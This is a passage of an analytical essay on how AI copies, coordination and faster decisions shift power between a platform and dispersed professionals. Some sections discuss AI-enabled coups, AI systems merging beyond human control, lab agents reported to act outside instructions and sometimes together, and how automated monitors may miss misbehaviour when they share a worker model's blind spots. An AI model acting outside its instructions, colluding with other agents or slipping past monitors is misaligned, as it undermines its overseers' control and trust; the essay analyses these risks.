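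The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weak. *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that CiviClick denies it, and Planning Magazine reports that the authority contacted about 175 people but never reached a definite conclusion. Five replies are too few to estimate how many emails were false. The case still shows that an organized interest can buy the appearance of a popular movement, and an AI-staffed firm could presumably do so more cheaply.

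Mass submissions can also come from real people. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) describes a go-kart track in Sydney that was in danger of losing its lease. After its operator appealed on social media, supporters used AI to help send the city 3,682 submissions, compared with a previous record of 800 for a development application. The operator boasted that council staff would need 45 days to read them.

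Officials have begun to protect their time. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) reports that a lawyers' representative told the Guardian that complaints to British councils had grown from about two pages to about 20. According to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, one member of Parliament's office has stopped answering "click to write to your MP" campaigns so it can concentrate on individual letters. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand on public services that officials or other credible sources blame on AI, though their method cannot establish that AI caused them. In 14 of these cases, governments made submissions harder, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions by internet address. Fees and in-person appointments are quick to introduce, but they deter poorer people most.

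California has tried a more precise remedy in Senate Bill 1159, which became law on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Under the law, agencies need not treat messages from AI systems as if they came from people. Someone who uses a chatbot to improve a letter keeps their rights as long as they write about as often as an ordinary person would.

Dispersed populations have more to lose than firms do if officials stop counting letters. A firm can still send lawyers and lobbyists, whose access does not depend on how many letters arrive, while a dispersed population often has little to show except its numbers. Its members would have to prove they care by turning up, paying or leaving the platform, and AI does not make any of these easier.

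### Whether augmented people need each other less

People also join associations to get help for themselves. Olson thought that many large associations survived because they sold members something useful, such as insurance or advice, and used part of the income to lobby for goods that nonmembers would enjoy too. An AI assistant that gives the same advice for free removes one reason to join.

More people seem to be pursuing claims on their own. Media Drum World reports that new single-claimant cases at British employment tribunals rose 28% in a year, to 14,000 between April and June. "Everyone's got a free lawyer now," one employer said. The figures don't isolate the effect of AI or show whether these claimants would otherwise have gone to a union.

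An opinion essay in The New Republic goes further, arguing that unions grew among people who shared a craft and a workplace, and that AI scatters professional workers before they come to see themselves as a group. It offers no union membership data to support this, and it concedes that the shared experience of losing work may eventually produce new solidarity.

An association can lose members without becoming weaker if AI cuts its campaign costs enough. Suppose 10,000 of the professionals each paid an association $100 a year for advice and contract templates, and it spent $10 of each fee on campaigning. That would put $100,000 towards a $2 million campaign, for a 5% chance of success. Now suppose that AI assistants replace the advice, four in five members leave, and AI cuts the campaign's cost to $200,000. The remaining members would contribute $20,000, for a 10% chance. The association would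 have a lower chance of success than before only if more than nine in ten members left.

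## What could an organization staffed by AI copies do that a human one cannot?

The platform's owners can buy the same AI as the professionals, and they could use it to replace employees as well as to cut the cost of lawyers and lobbyists. A firm with 10,000 employees is a large group of people with their own interests, so it has a free-rider problem much like the one that weakens the fee campaign. Companies limit this problem with managers, bonuses and audits, which are expensive and never work completely. If the owners could staff the firm with copies of one AI system, they might have a much smaller free-rider problem.

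### Hidden effort

A boss can usually see what a team produced but not how hard each member worked, a difficulty economists call *hidden action*. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) describes the problem of paying people who can observe the team's total output but not one another's effort. Suppose ten consultants split their fees equally, and any of them could bring in another $100 by working an extra hour that she values at $30. The extra hour would leave the team $70 better off, but her share of the fee is only $10, so she doesn't work it.

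Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that this is why firms have bosses. A boss specializes in watching the others and keeps whatever is left after paying them, and so has a reason to watch well. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found another use for an owner. If the ten consultants divide everything they earn among themselves, they cannot each receive the full $100 from their own extra hour, because that would mean paying out $1,000 for every $100 earned. An outside owner can promise the team its full pay if it reaches a target and keep the money if it falls short. If the target is high enough to need everyone, a consultant who leaves early loses her whole pay. Holmstrom concluded that firms that partly separate ownership from labor will have an advantage over partnerships that share out all they earn.

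The 100,000 professionals are closer to the partnership, because nobody in their campaign can assign each member a task and withhold payment if the group falls short.

### What gets lost between the top and the bottom

A hard-working staff can still fail to do what the owners want, because instructions change as they pass down and reports change as they pass up. The economist Oliver Williamson called this *control loss* in a 1967 article, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote at length. He defined control, a, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. In a hierarchy with n levels, an instruction passes down n − 1 times. If a is the same each time, the share that survives to the bottom is

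A = aⁿ⁻¹

If each manager has ten direct reports, an organization with 100,000 production workers has six levels, including the workers, so each instruction is passed down five times. If each handoff preserves 90% of what the top manager wants (a = 0.9), the workers carry out 59% of it. If each preserves 99%, they carry out 95%.

Williamson used this to explain why firms stop growing. Suppose a production worker who did exactly what the owners wanted would bring in $100,000 a year after the cost of materials. The worker earns $50,000, and pay rises by half with each level of management. If the firm can sell any amount at the same price, his formula gives these annual profits:

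| Production workers | Hand-offs | Profit if a = 0.9 | Profit if a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | $14 million | $38 million |
| 10,000 | 4 | $68 million | $372 million |
| 100,000 | 5 | $23 million | $3.6 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | Loss of $5.7 billion | $35 billion |

Each new level multiplies the workforce by ten. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above intends, useful work grows only ninefold, while the wage bill per worker hardly changes. At 99%, the firm would run out of customers long before control loss stopped it from growing. So a modest improvement in how faithfully each level serves the one above could effectively remove the limit on a firm's size.

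Whether copies would bring that improvement depends on what causes the loss. Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who asked people to reproduce a drawing or a story one after another. After eighteen people had each redrawn the previous person's sketch, an owl had become a recognizable cat, though none of them had a motive to change it. Williamson concluded that control loss occurs even when subordinates share their superiors' objectives, and is worse when they don't. A staff with identical goals would remove only the loss caused by differing objectives. The rest depends on how accurately the staff pass on information.

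Economists have disputed how much hierarchy itself is to blame. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that control loss need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, citing a later mathematical refutation. If Calvo and Wellisz were right, AI workers would fit their condition well, since an owner can record everything they do and inspect the record at any time. But an inspector who reads the whole record may still misreport it to the next level up.

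van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated how the quality of communication inside an organization changes over time. In their model, control eventually falls so low that the people at the top lack the information to work out what is wrong, even if nothing outside the organization changes. The result depends on their assumption that every exchange garbles a little and that the damage can build up. A human firm has no way to return its staff to the state they were in when things worked, and software might.

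### Staff who keep the same loyalties

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman describes how an employer could vet *whole brain emulations*, hypothetical programs that mimic a human brain closely enough to do the person's job. The employer could save an emulation's state, put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly for signs of disloyalty. Every copy of the saved state would start work with the motives that had passed these checks. Shulman accepted that copies' values might change as their experiences diverged, a worry he traces to a debate involving the economist Robin Hanson. He proposed deleting each copy after a limited time and starting a fresh one.

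Human performance varies with sleep, boredom and distraction, so an employer could save an emulation at its best moment and use a copy from that moment for each short task. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for work that takes less than an hour. An employer could also train thousands or millions of copies by different methods and build the next generation from the best performers.

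The platform could use such a method to choose its phone negotiator. It could run hundreds of practice arguments about the fee, keep the version that concedes least, and give every professional who calls a fresh copy. A human agent who hears the same complaint forty times may start to agree with it, or hand out refunds to end the call, but each new copy would be as firm as the first.

Shulman used the term *superorganism* for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argued that its members could solve collective action problems without any law to bind them, and that competition would favor such groups over emulations that cared about their own survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "copy clan" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a similar idea, a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal.

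According to Shulman, a state might also staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one tested mind, perhaps with one copy to watch each resident. He thought the copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or permanent totalitarian rule. Two states that distrusted each other could also form joint inspection teams from both sides' copies, and reset the teams regularly so that neither side learned the other's secrets.

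Shulman's argument needs whole brain emulations that accept their own deletion, and nobody has built a whole brain emulation. He suggests that some would accept it because they saw a recent copy as a continuation of themselves or valued the cause more than their survival. This step is easier in practice with today's AI models, since a developer can already start each session from the same stored model. Testing is harder, because the organization relies on the tests to select a loyal model, and every copy will have any flaw the tests miss.

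### Merging instead of bargaining

An organization could also get a staff without conflicting goals by merging different AI systems. In a 2008 mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, the computer scientist Wei Dai noted that companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each will hide things from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds the agency costs of a bigger firm. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for two AI systems, because they could create a third that pursued both their goals.

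If each system had a *utility function*, which scores every outcome by how much the system wants it, the new one could maximize a weighted sum:

U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

The two would still have to bargain over w, but they might do so only once and have no separate interests to protect afterwards. Each would also need to know that the other's stated goals were its real ones and that the new system would do what they had agreed.

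In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AI systems that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't count on those laws to protect them. Dai also argued that a system that lets humans shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that does not, which would put the more controllable system at a disadvantage.

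Current AI models have no utility functions that anyone could read out and combine. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, from the same year, doesn't require them and assumes only that a firm's workers are copies of an AI system that tries to do what the chief executive wants. This firm would avoid nearly all the internal costs that come from people wanting different things, such as monitoring and office politics, so it could grow much larger than a human firm. Dai thought some countries might foresee this and put their whole economies under one system, and that rivals who refused might be unable to compete.

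In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, working with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. These copies could set every product's strategy and answer every customer, and the firm would no longer have employees who pursue goals other than its profits. The firm could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

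Patel's firm is also meant to reduce garbled messages. A central AI system would send out specialized copies and then absorb what they learned, through summaries or by changing its own internal parameters. The copies would communicate through the internal representations a model computes with instead of written reports. In Williamson's terms, this would push a towards 1 and reduce the number of levels, since a manager that runs on more computers can supervise more staff. Patel thinks a very large firm can still drift away from what customers want, and needs profits and losses in a real market to correct it.

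Patel is 25% confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He also expects one agency problem to get worse, because the AI system running the firm would have full information about what happens in it, while outside shareholders would have as little as they do today. If the platform had thousands of small shareholders, the losses that employees used to cause its owners might instead come from the boardroom. The professionals would gain little from that change, since they would still face a single decision-maker.

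### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

Even an organization with a perfectly obedient staff may need to leave decisions to whoever is on the spot. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the knowledge behind good decisions is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what follows if AI can collect and use that knowledge.

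The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The three first decide who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. They then split the proceeds, and each gets the average of what they would add by joining the others, taken over every order in which the three could join. A manager who owns her café can run it alone if talks fail, which raises her share and gives her more reason to make the effort. A headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them.

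Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager when she works with headquarters and only her own café. Coordinating the cafés multiplies this value by λ, and α is the fraction of v that she could realize alone. Two terms differ between the arrangements. If headquarters owns the cafés, her incentive includes λv/6. If she owns hers, it includes v/6 + αv/2. The sixth is the chance, in a random order of joining, that she joins when only headquarters is there, and the half is the chance that she joins before headquarters does. Headquarters always has at least as much incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certain to do better when

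λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a fifth of the value on her own, central ownership is better when coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable, and it can sometimes be better below that level.

Hayek's objection applies when the manager cannot pass on what she knows. Even if headquarters owns the ovens, it doesn't know what to bake without her, so it gains nothing from coordination and she should own the café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can learn much of this knowledge from sales data, transcripts and the habits of skilled workers, and turn it into records that headquarters can copy. The condition above then applies again.

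Headquarters also has to be able to process what it collects. If there are N cafés and it can handle only K of them, central ownership is certain to do better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 1/5, a headquarters that can handle 50 cafés needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 2.4. If AI lets it handle all 100, coordination needs to multiply that value by only about 1.2.

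This logic is relevant to the fee dispute, although the professionals are not the platform's employees. A translator who knows her clients' tastes can threaten to leave and take some of the business with her. If the platform's AI can learn those tastes from years of messages, drafts and reviews, she can take less business with her. In the model, this lowers her α and weakens her bargaining position even before the platform raises its fees.

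Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralization in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters that told each store when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said managers were there to execute the plan, not to make it. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The share of US retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, mostly in sales rather than headcount.

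This evidence fits the model but cannot show that AI will have the same effect. It comes mostly from ordinary computing, and retail chains also grew for other reasons, such as cheaper sourcing and expansion into new regions. The two cases are also successes picked from one industry. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that the trends need not predict what more powerful AI will do. They expect some decisions to stay local where situations are rare, signals take too long to travel or the law requires a human, but they think such cases will shrink as a share of the economy.

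### Knowledge that flows the other way

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb agrees that AI could centralize power but thinks it could also decentralize it. He points out that headquarters has its own know-how in marketing, supply chains and demand forecasting, while a franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge easy to copy, the café manager may no longer need headquarters. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation challenge. He also expects AI to spread quickly, as the internet did, if several suppliers keep competing.

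Brynjolfsson and Hitzig anticipated part of this. They accept that their argument runs in reverse when headquarters' knowledge moves outward, but hold that central control still wins where decisions depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is therefore about how large λ is in practice and whose knowledge AI copies more easily. Neither side has measured these. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see the one-person, billion-dollar company that Sam Altman predicts as an example of centralization, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralization.

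Goldfarb's best example is marketplaces such as Amazon's, where large numbers of small sellers make their own business decisions while the platform provides coordination. The example is less comforting in a fee dispute, because the professionals are in the same position. Each runs an independent business, perhaps a better one than before, but one firm still sets the fee for all of them. AI could spread out decisions about running a business while leaving one firm to set the terms of trade.

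### Staff who can refuse

Agency loss, the effort an organization loses when employees don't do what its owners want, sometimes protects people outside the organization. An employee who thinks an order is wrong may work slowly, leak the memo or resign, and that may be the only warning the people affected by the order get. For example, if the platform planned to hide its fee increase in a change to the payment schedule, an uneasy accountant could tip off the professionals.

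The stakes are highest when the employer is a state. *AI-enabled coups* argues that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. A coup needs soldiers who will cooperate, and in mature democracies most soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when their leaders could keep the other forces from stepping in, so a leader with a few battalions of obedient machines might not need to automate the whole army. After the coup, the ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped.

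Copies also change the odds that somebody refuses an order. Suppose 1,000 soldiers receive an illegal order, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. About 50 will refuse, and the chance that nobody does is practically zero. If the order goes to 1,000 copies of one model that all respond alike, there is a 95% chance that none refuses and a 5% chance that all do. Because the copies respond alike, a developer who trained the model to refuse such orders reliably would have built a stronger check than a human army provides.

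*AI-enabled coups* expects public pressure for AI systems that follow the law and does not assume they will obey blindly, but it gives several reasons why that pressure may fail. Leaders have legitimate authority and an interest in loyal systems, and a crisis can rush deployment. The right behavior is also hard to specify. A military system may have instructions to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. Officials may not trust a machine to make that judgment. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for whether the orders are legal.

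Its proposed safeguards would bring back part of the lost check. Developers would train systems to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, which would restore some of the independence between soldiers because an order would have to get past models with different training. They would also make sure that no one person directs enough military AI to seize power. No comparable rule would make the AI accountant at a private firm like the platform warn the professionals about a hidden fee. The firm would choose how its accountant behaves, within the limits that the law and the model's developer set.

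## Do copied AI workers really share their owner's goals?

The platform's owners may hope that a copied staff will act like a single mind under their control. For that to happen, the copies must share the same goals, coordinate well and have goals that match the owners'. Any of these can be true without the others. A thousand copies that all aim to please customers share a goal, but they might still send each professional two contradictory emails about the fee. Copies that coordinate well might also carry out a policy the owners would have forbidden, such as waiving the fee for anyone who threatens to leave.

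### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Robin Hanson replied to Shulman's case for superorganisms in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that many things besides values affect coordination, so workers with identical aims can still coordinate badly.

Hanson also doubted that the copies would keep agreeing. He thought Shulman was treating a mind's values as a small file that is easy to duplicate. If values instead depend on everything else the mind has learned, copies that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things, and finding and correcting those differences could take a lot of work. Hanson saw a similar pattern in biology, where the parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and in human institutions, where a team shares them more closely than a nation.

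Hanson objected that Shulman's remedy for drift, replacing each working copy with a fresh one, would leave the employer with less skilled workers. A copy that spends a year on legal translation learns things that a copy working on tax disputes does not, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned. An employer who allows only one version has to pick the one that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

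Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains Shulman described. An emulation could agree, before it existed, to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its expenses. A society of emulations would need property law anyway, to stop one person's copies from robbing or enslaving another's, and applying that law among copies of the same person would add little expense. He granted that copies of one highly trained worker could "coordinate a bit better", but saw no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

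Neither man measured these gains. Hanson mainly argued against the idea that one integrated mind would end up running civilization, but the platform can beat its professionals without growing nearly that large. A small improvement may be enough, as it was for the largest firms in Williamson's arithmetic.

Hanson's point about drift applies only partly to today's AI models, since sessions that start from the same stored model have the same training. But each session collects its own instructions and records, and an organization that erases these to keep its AI workers alike also loses what they learned.

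### What teams of AI agents lose

Today's AI agents allow a partial test of how well copies coordinate, because a team can be made up of several copies of one model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis and software repair. It tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, which team members had to split among themselves.

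Teams did best on financial analysis, where several agents could search at once. Teams with a central coordinator scored 0.631, which was 80.8% higher than the 0.349 for one agent. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a lone agent. A lone agent that had to craft a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

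Teamwork also added overhead, from 58% when the members never communicated with one another to 515% when they had both a coordinator and direct contact. By a measure based on the agents' transcripts, errors caused about 17 times as much extra work in teams that pooled their results without checking them, and about four times as much in teams with a coordinator that checked the results. The share of failed tasks rose much less, by roughly 10% to 30%.

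The fixed budget is a strict test, because a rich firm could buy more computing power for a larger team. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that pattern continues, better models will make teams less useful for any task that one agent can handle, and the firm may need fewer handoffs.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) measures the cost of coordination by comparing a team with a lone agent that has all the information:

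coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate ÷ lone agent's success rate)

If the lone agent solves 80 of 100 problems and the team solves 60, the team's loss is 25%. By this measure, teams of two lost 15% to 49%, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder problems. Members communicated more sparsely as the team grew, even though they needed to communicate more.

Researchers who study failed runs often trace the problem to a point where one agent depends on another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of seven popular systems for running agent teams, which often did little better than a single agent. About 42% of the failures came from how people had set up the team, such as giving agents unclear roles, and another 37% came from misunderstandings between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or missing information. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026)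 describes a study of code-writing teams that traced three quarters of the failures it analyzed to the handoff between the agent that planned and the agent that wrote the code. These failures don't require conflicting goals, because information can get lost or changed between agents that have no reason to distort it.

How AI agents are organized matters a good deal. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) adds up the overhead of making one agent's work usable by the next, including extra messages, lost detail, shifts in meaning and checking. Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organization, and the forms borrowed from human offices did worst. A committee that debated in ordinary prose was 24 percentage points less likely to succeed than a lone agent, and a hierarchy was almost 12 points less likely. Agents that worked from a shared record of tasks and evidence did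 much better, as did a system that chose an arrangement for each task.

A simulation's results depend partly on the costs its designer assumes, so Liu also ran real models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a small set of tasks, with 12 runs per arrangement. The efficiency score rises with quality and success and falls with cost.

| Arrangement | Simulated chance of success, compared with one agent | Quality in real runs, out of 100 | Handoffs per real run | Efficiency in real runs |
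|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | – | 92.0 | 0 | 81.4 |
| Pipeline of specialists | 5 points lower | 89.0 | 3 | 39.9 |
| Shared record | 19 points higher | 94.1 | 4 | 45.1 |
| Adaptive system | 23 points higher | 92.6 | 2.75 | 53.6 |

In the real runs, the shared record improved quality by two points and cut efficiency by almost half. The lone agent succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so a team could add little on these tasks. They are a poor guide to work too large for one agent, which is what a firm needs a staff for.

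### A central planner against a market

*Why Coase needs Hayek*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a small test of the kind of central planning that Patel imagined, using current models on 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In one arrangement, a strong model split each task among three workers, criticized the combined answer and revised it. In another, three models bid for each task, and a judge scored the winner's answer and updated that model's reputation. A strong model also did every task alone.

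The market and the lone model both averaged 7.2 out of 10, with the market costing $1.34 in total and the lone model $1.69. The planner averaged 6.7 and cost $5.33. The planner had its best chance when a task divided cleanly, as in one coding job where separate workers could tidy different parts of a program. The lone model did best on coding overall, because most of those tasks required one worker to keep track of the whole design.

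The market did best on reasoning, with 7.1 against 5.1 for the lone model and 5.2 for the planner. This seems to be because a different model could try when one failed. The bids don't explain the lead, since the models judged their own abilities poorly. Much of the lead came from a single probability puzzle that only the market runs solved, and 15 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

The result fits Hanson's view that trade can do much of what shared values are supposed to do. It is less encouraging for the professionals, because a firm can run such a market internally and keep the savings. But the market works only if its models fail in different ways, and in a firm staffed by copies of one model they would not.

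### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose the platform's AI lawyer overlooks an unlawful clause in one contract out of ten, and two more AI lawyers check its work. All three would miss the clause in only one contract out of a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but still in one out of ten if they are copies that overlook the same clauses. Liu calls this kind of second opinion "pseudo-diversity". Debate among the copies may not help, since *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which pressure to agree led agents to suppress correct minority views.

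Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, observed the effect of similar judgment in a game. In each round, N commuters choose between two identical roads, and a road with n commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If a share p of them takes one road, the average journey in minutes is

60 + 160 × (p − ½)²

An even split takes everyone 60 minutes, and if all choose the same road the journey takes 100.

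Ezaki and colleagues gave 50 agents, all running on one GPT model, a daily message that named the road with less traffic the day before. The average journey took 64 minutes. When they added a warning that many drivers would see the same message and switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road could have cut the journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Agents rarely did, even when the runs lasted 100 rounds.

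People handled the same warning well. The experiment had 480 human participants, half of them in 12 all-human groups of 20. Six of these groups received the warning and six received only the previous day's travel times, and both sets averaged about 62 minutes. Traffic may have stayed balanced because some people habitually took the recommended road and others habitually avoided it, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The other 240 people played in 24 mixed groups with AI agents, where everyone received the warning. The first and last rows of the table come from separate runs.

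| Agents among 20 drivers | People's average journey (minutes) | Agents' average journey (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

In groups with ten or more agents, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. This suggests one weakness of a uniform staff. If a professional finds an argument that gets a refund from one copy of the platform's support agent, it will probably work on the other copies too, and she can share it with everyone else. But once the firm noticed, it could change all the copies at once.

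The pile-up depended on the model. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini also became more likely to avoid the recommended road, but the warning added only about three and five minutes to their average journeys, respectively. The original GPT model did better when it reasoned before answering, averaging 70 and 75 minutes at two reasoning settings. But reasoning did not always prevent crowding, as a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

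The agents in this game chose separately and could not talk to one another. In that respect they were more like the personal assistants of separate people than the staff of one firm, since a firm that owned all 50 cars could send 25 down each road. This kind of failure may therefore be a greater risk for augmented people whose assistants run on the same model than for the firm. The firm is still at risk when nobody knows the right answer in advance, as with its AI lawyers. Giving the copies different information may help. In groups of 20 agents, the average journey took 95 minutes when all of them received the warning, 71 when none did, and 65 when five received it and the rest saw only travel times.

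### Whether the copies serve the owners

If the copies have the wrong aims, good coordination makes matters worse for their owners. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that their own agents had acted outside their instructions, sometimes together. These disclosures show that owners cannot take a model's loyalty for granted, even when they built it themselves.

Patel concedes that outside shareholders would know "roughly nothing" compared with an AI management. This matters because shareholders today learn about misconduct partly when executives fall out, resign or talk to the press, and copies of one model may do none of these things. Patel relies on a market correction that he says is slow, so a profitable firm could divert money from its shareholders for years before this showed in its accounts.

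Owners who run the firm themselves would have a milder version of the same problem, because they can't check everything their staff does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its own agents in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked more than 21,000 of the month's decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second automated system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

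People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and depend on software to choose it. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor often misses it when they do. An owner who used copies of one model to do the work and to check it would have more reason for doubt, because the checker might share the worker's blind spots.

### How far AI staffing has gone

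Anthropic has also published the most detailed measure of how much of a company's work AI does. Its index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to work AI does with no human in the loop. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

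These figures need some caution. Anthropic derived them from its internal records, including Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. More broadly, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, concludes that public knowledge of the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

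Newer figures support the same conclusion. A company report described in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* found that AI agents at Anthropic now work six hours for every hour that employees work, though an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Rai's November 2026 article on the company's filing for a stock market listing, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions in September. It also reports that since April, the monthly value of the company's own use of Claude, measured at the prices it charges customers rather than at cost, has exceeded its monthly spending on personnel, excluding stock awards.

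In an independent study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic from August to late October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that the company's researchers use its models mainly as assistants, not replacements. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the gain to AI's help with research. It also saw signs that fully autonomous work could soon matter more. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

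On these figures, Anthropic is not yet an AI-staffed organization, although AI agents log most of its working hours and write most of its code. Such an organization needs only a few people to direct it, but Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Anthropic is probably also well ahead of most firms in using AI because it builds the tools itself, and according to its staffing report, much of what it does can't be replicated across the economy.

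Anthropic still needs those people partly because someone has to read and organize what the agents produce. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that covered the same staffing report, describes human attention and judgment as the limit on the company's output. In April, one in five employees said their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing several copies of Claude. Meeting time per employee rose 20% in a year, and employees repeatedly said they needed to agree on things in person.

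## How much does faster decision-making help the organization?

People at a firm may struggle to read everything its AI agents produce, but the platform can still decide in a day, because only its few owners have to agree. An association of professionals that consults its members might take 90 days. While it prepares one response, the firm can make this many moves:

association's decision cycle ÷ firm's decision cycle = 90 ÷ 1 = 90

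The ratio overstates the firm's advantage. A platform rarely has 90 useful moves to make, and clients would soon tire of prices that changed every day.

### Boyd's loop

The idea that the side with the shorter decision cycle wins comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who studied air combat. He divided a decision into observing, orienting (making sense of what one sees), deciding and acting, which soldiers and managers now call the OODA loop. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd talked about "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s but did not sketch the loop until the early 1990s.

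In charts reproduced on the website Slightly East of New (2010), Boyd advised operating faster than an adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's decision loop, which means acting again before the other side has answered the last action. The adversary is then always working from an outdated picture of events and becomes confused. Boyd's loop now underpins the US military's plans for joint command and control, according to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*.

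The platform could use the same method by raising the fee on Monday, replacing it with a "visibility charge" on Thursday and offering a discount the next week to anyone who accepts the new terms. Members who joined the discussion on different days would be arguing about different charges. Unlike a pilot who loses a dogfight, though, professionals can contest a charge months later, and a court can order refunds.

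### Moves that a slow opponent can undo

The fee increase brings in about $55,000 a day. If the professionals get it reversed after 90 days, the delay costs them $4.9 million, or $49 each. If the firm would otherwise have kept the increase for five years, they still save 95% of the $100 million they would have paid.

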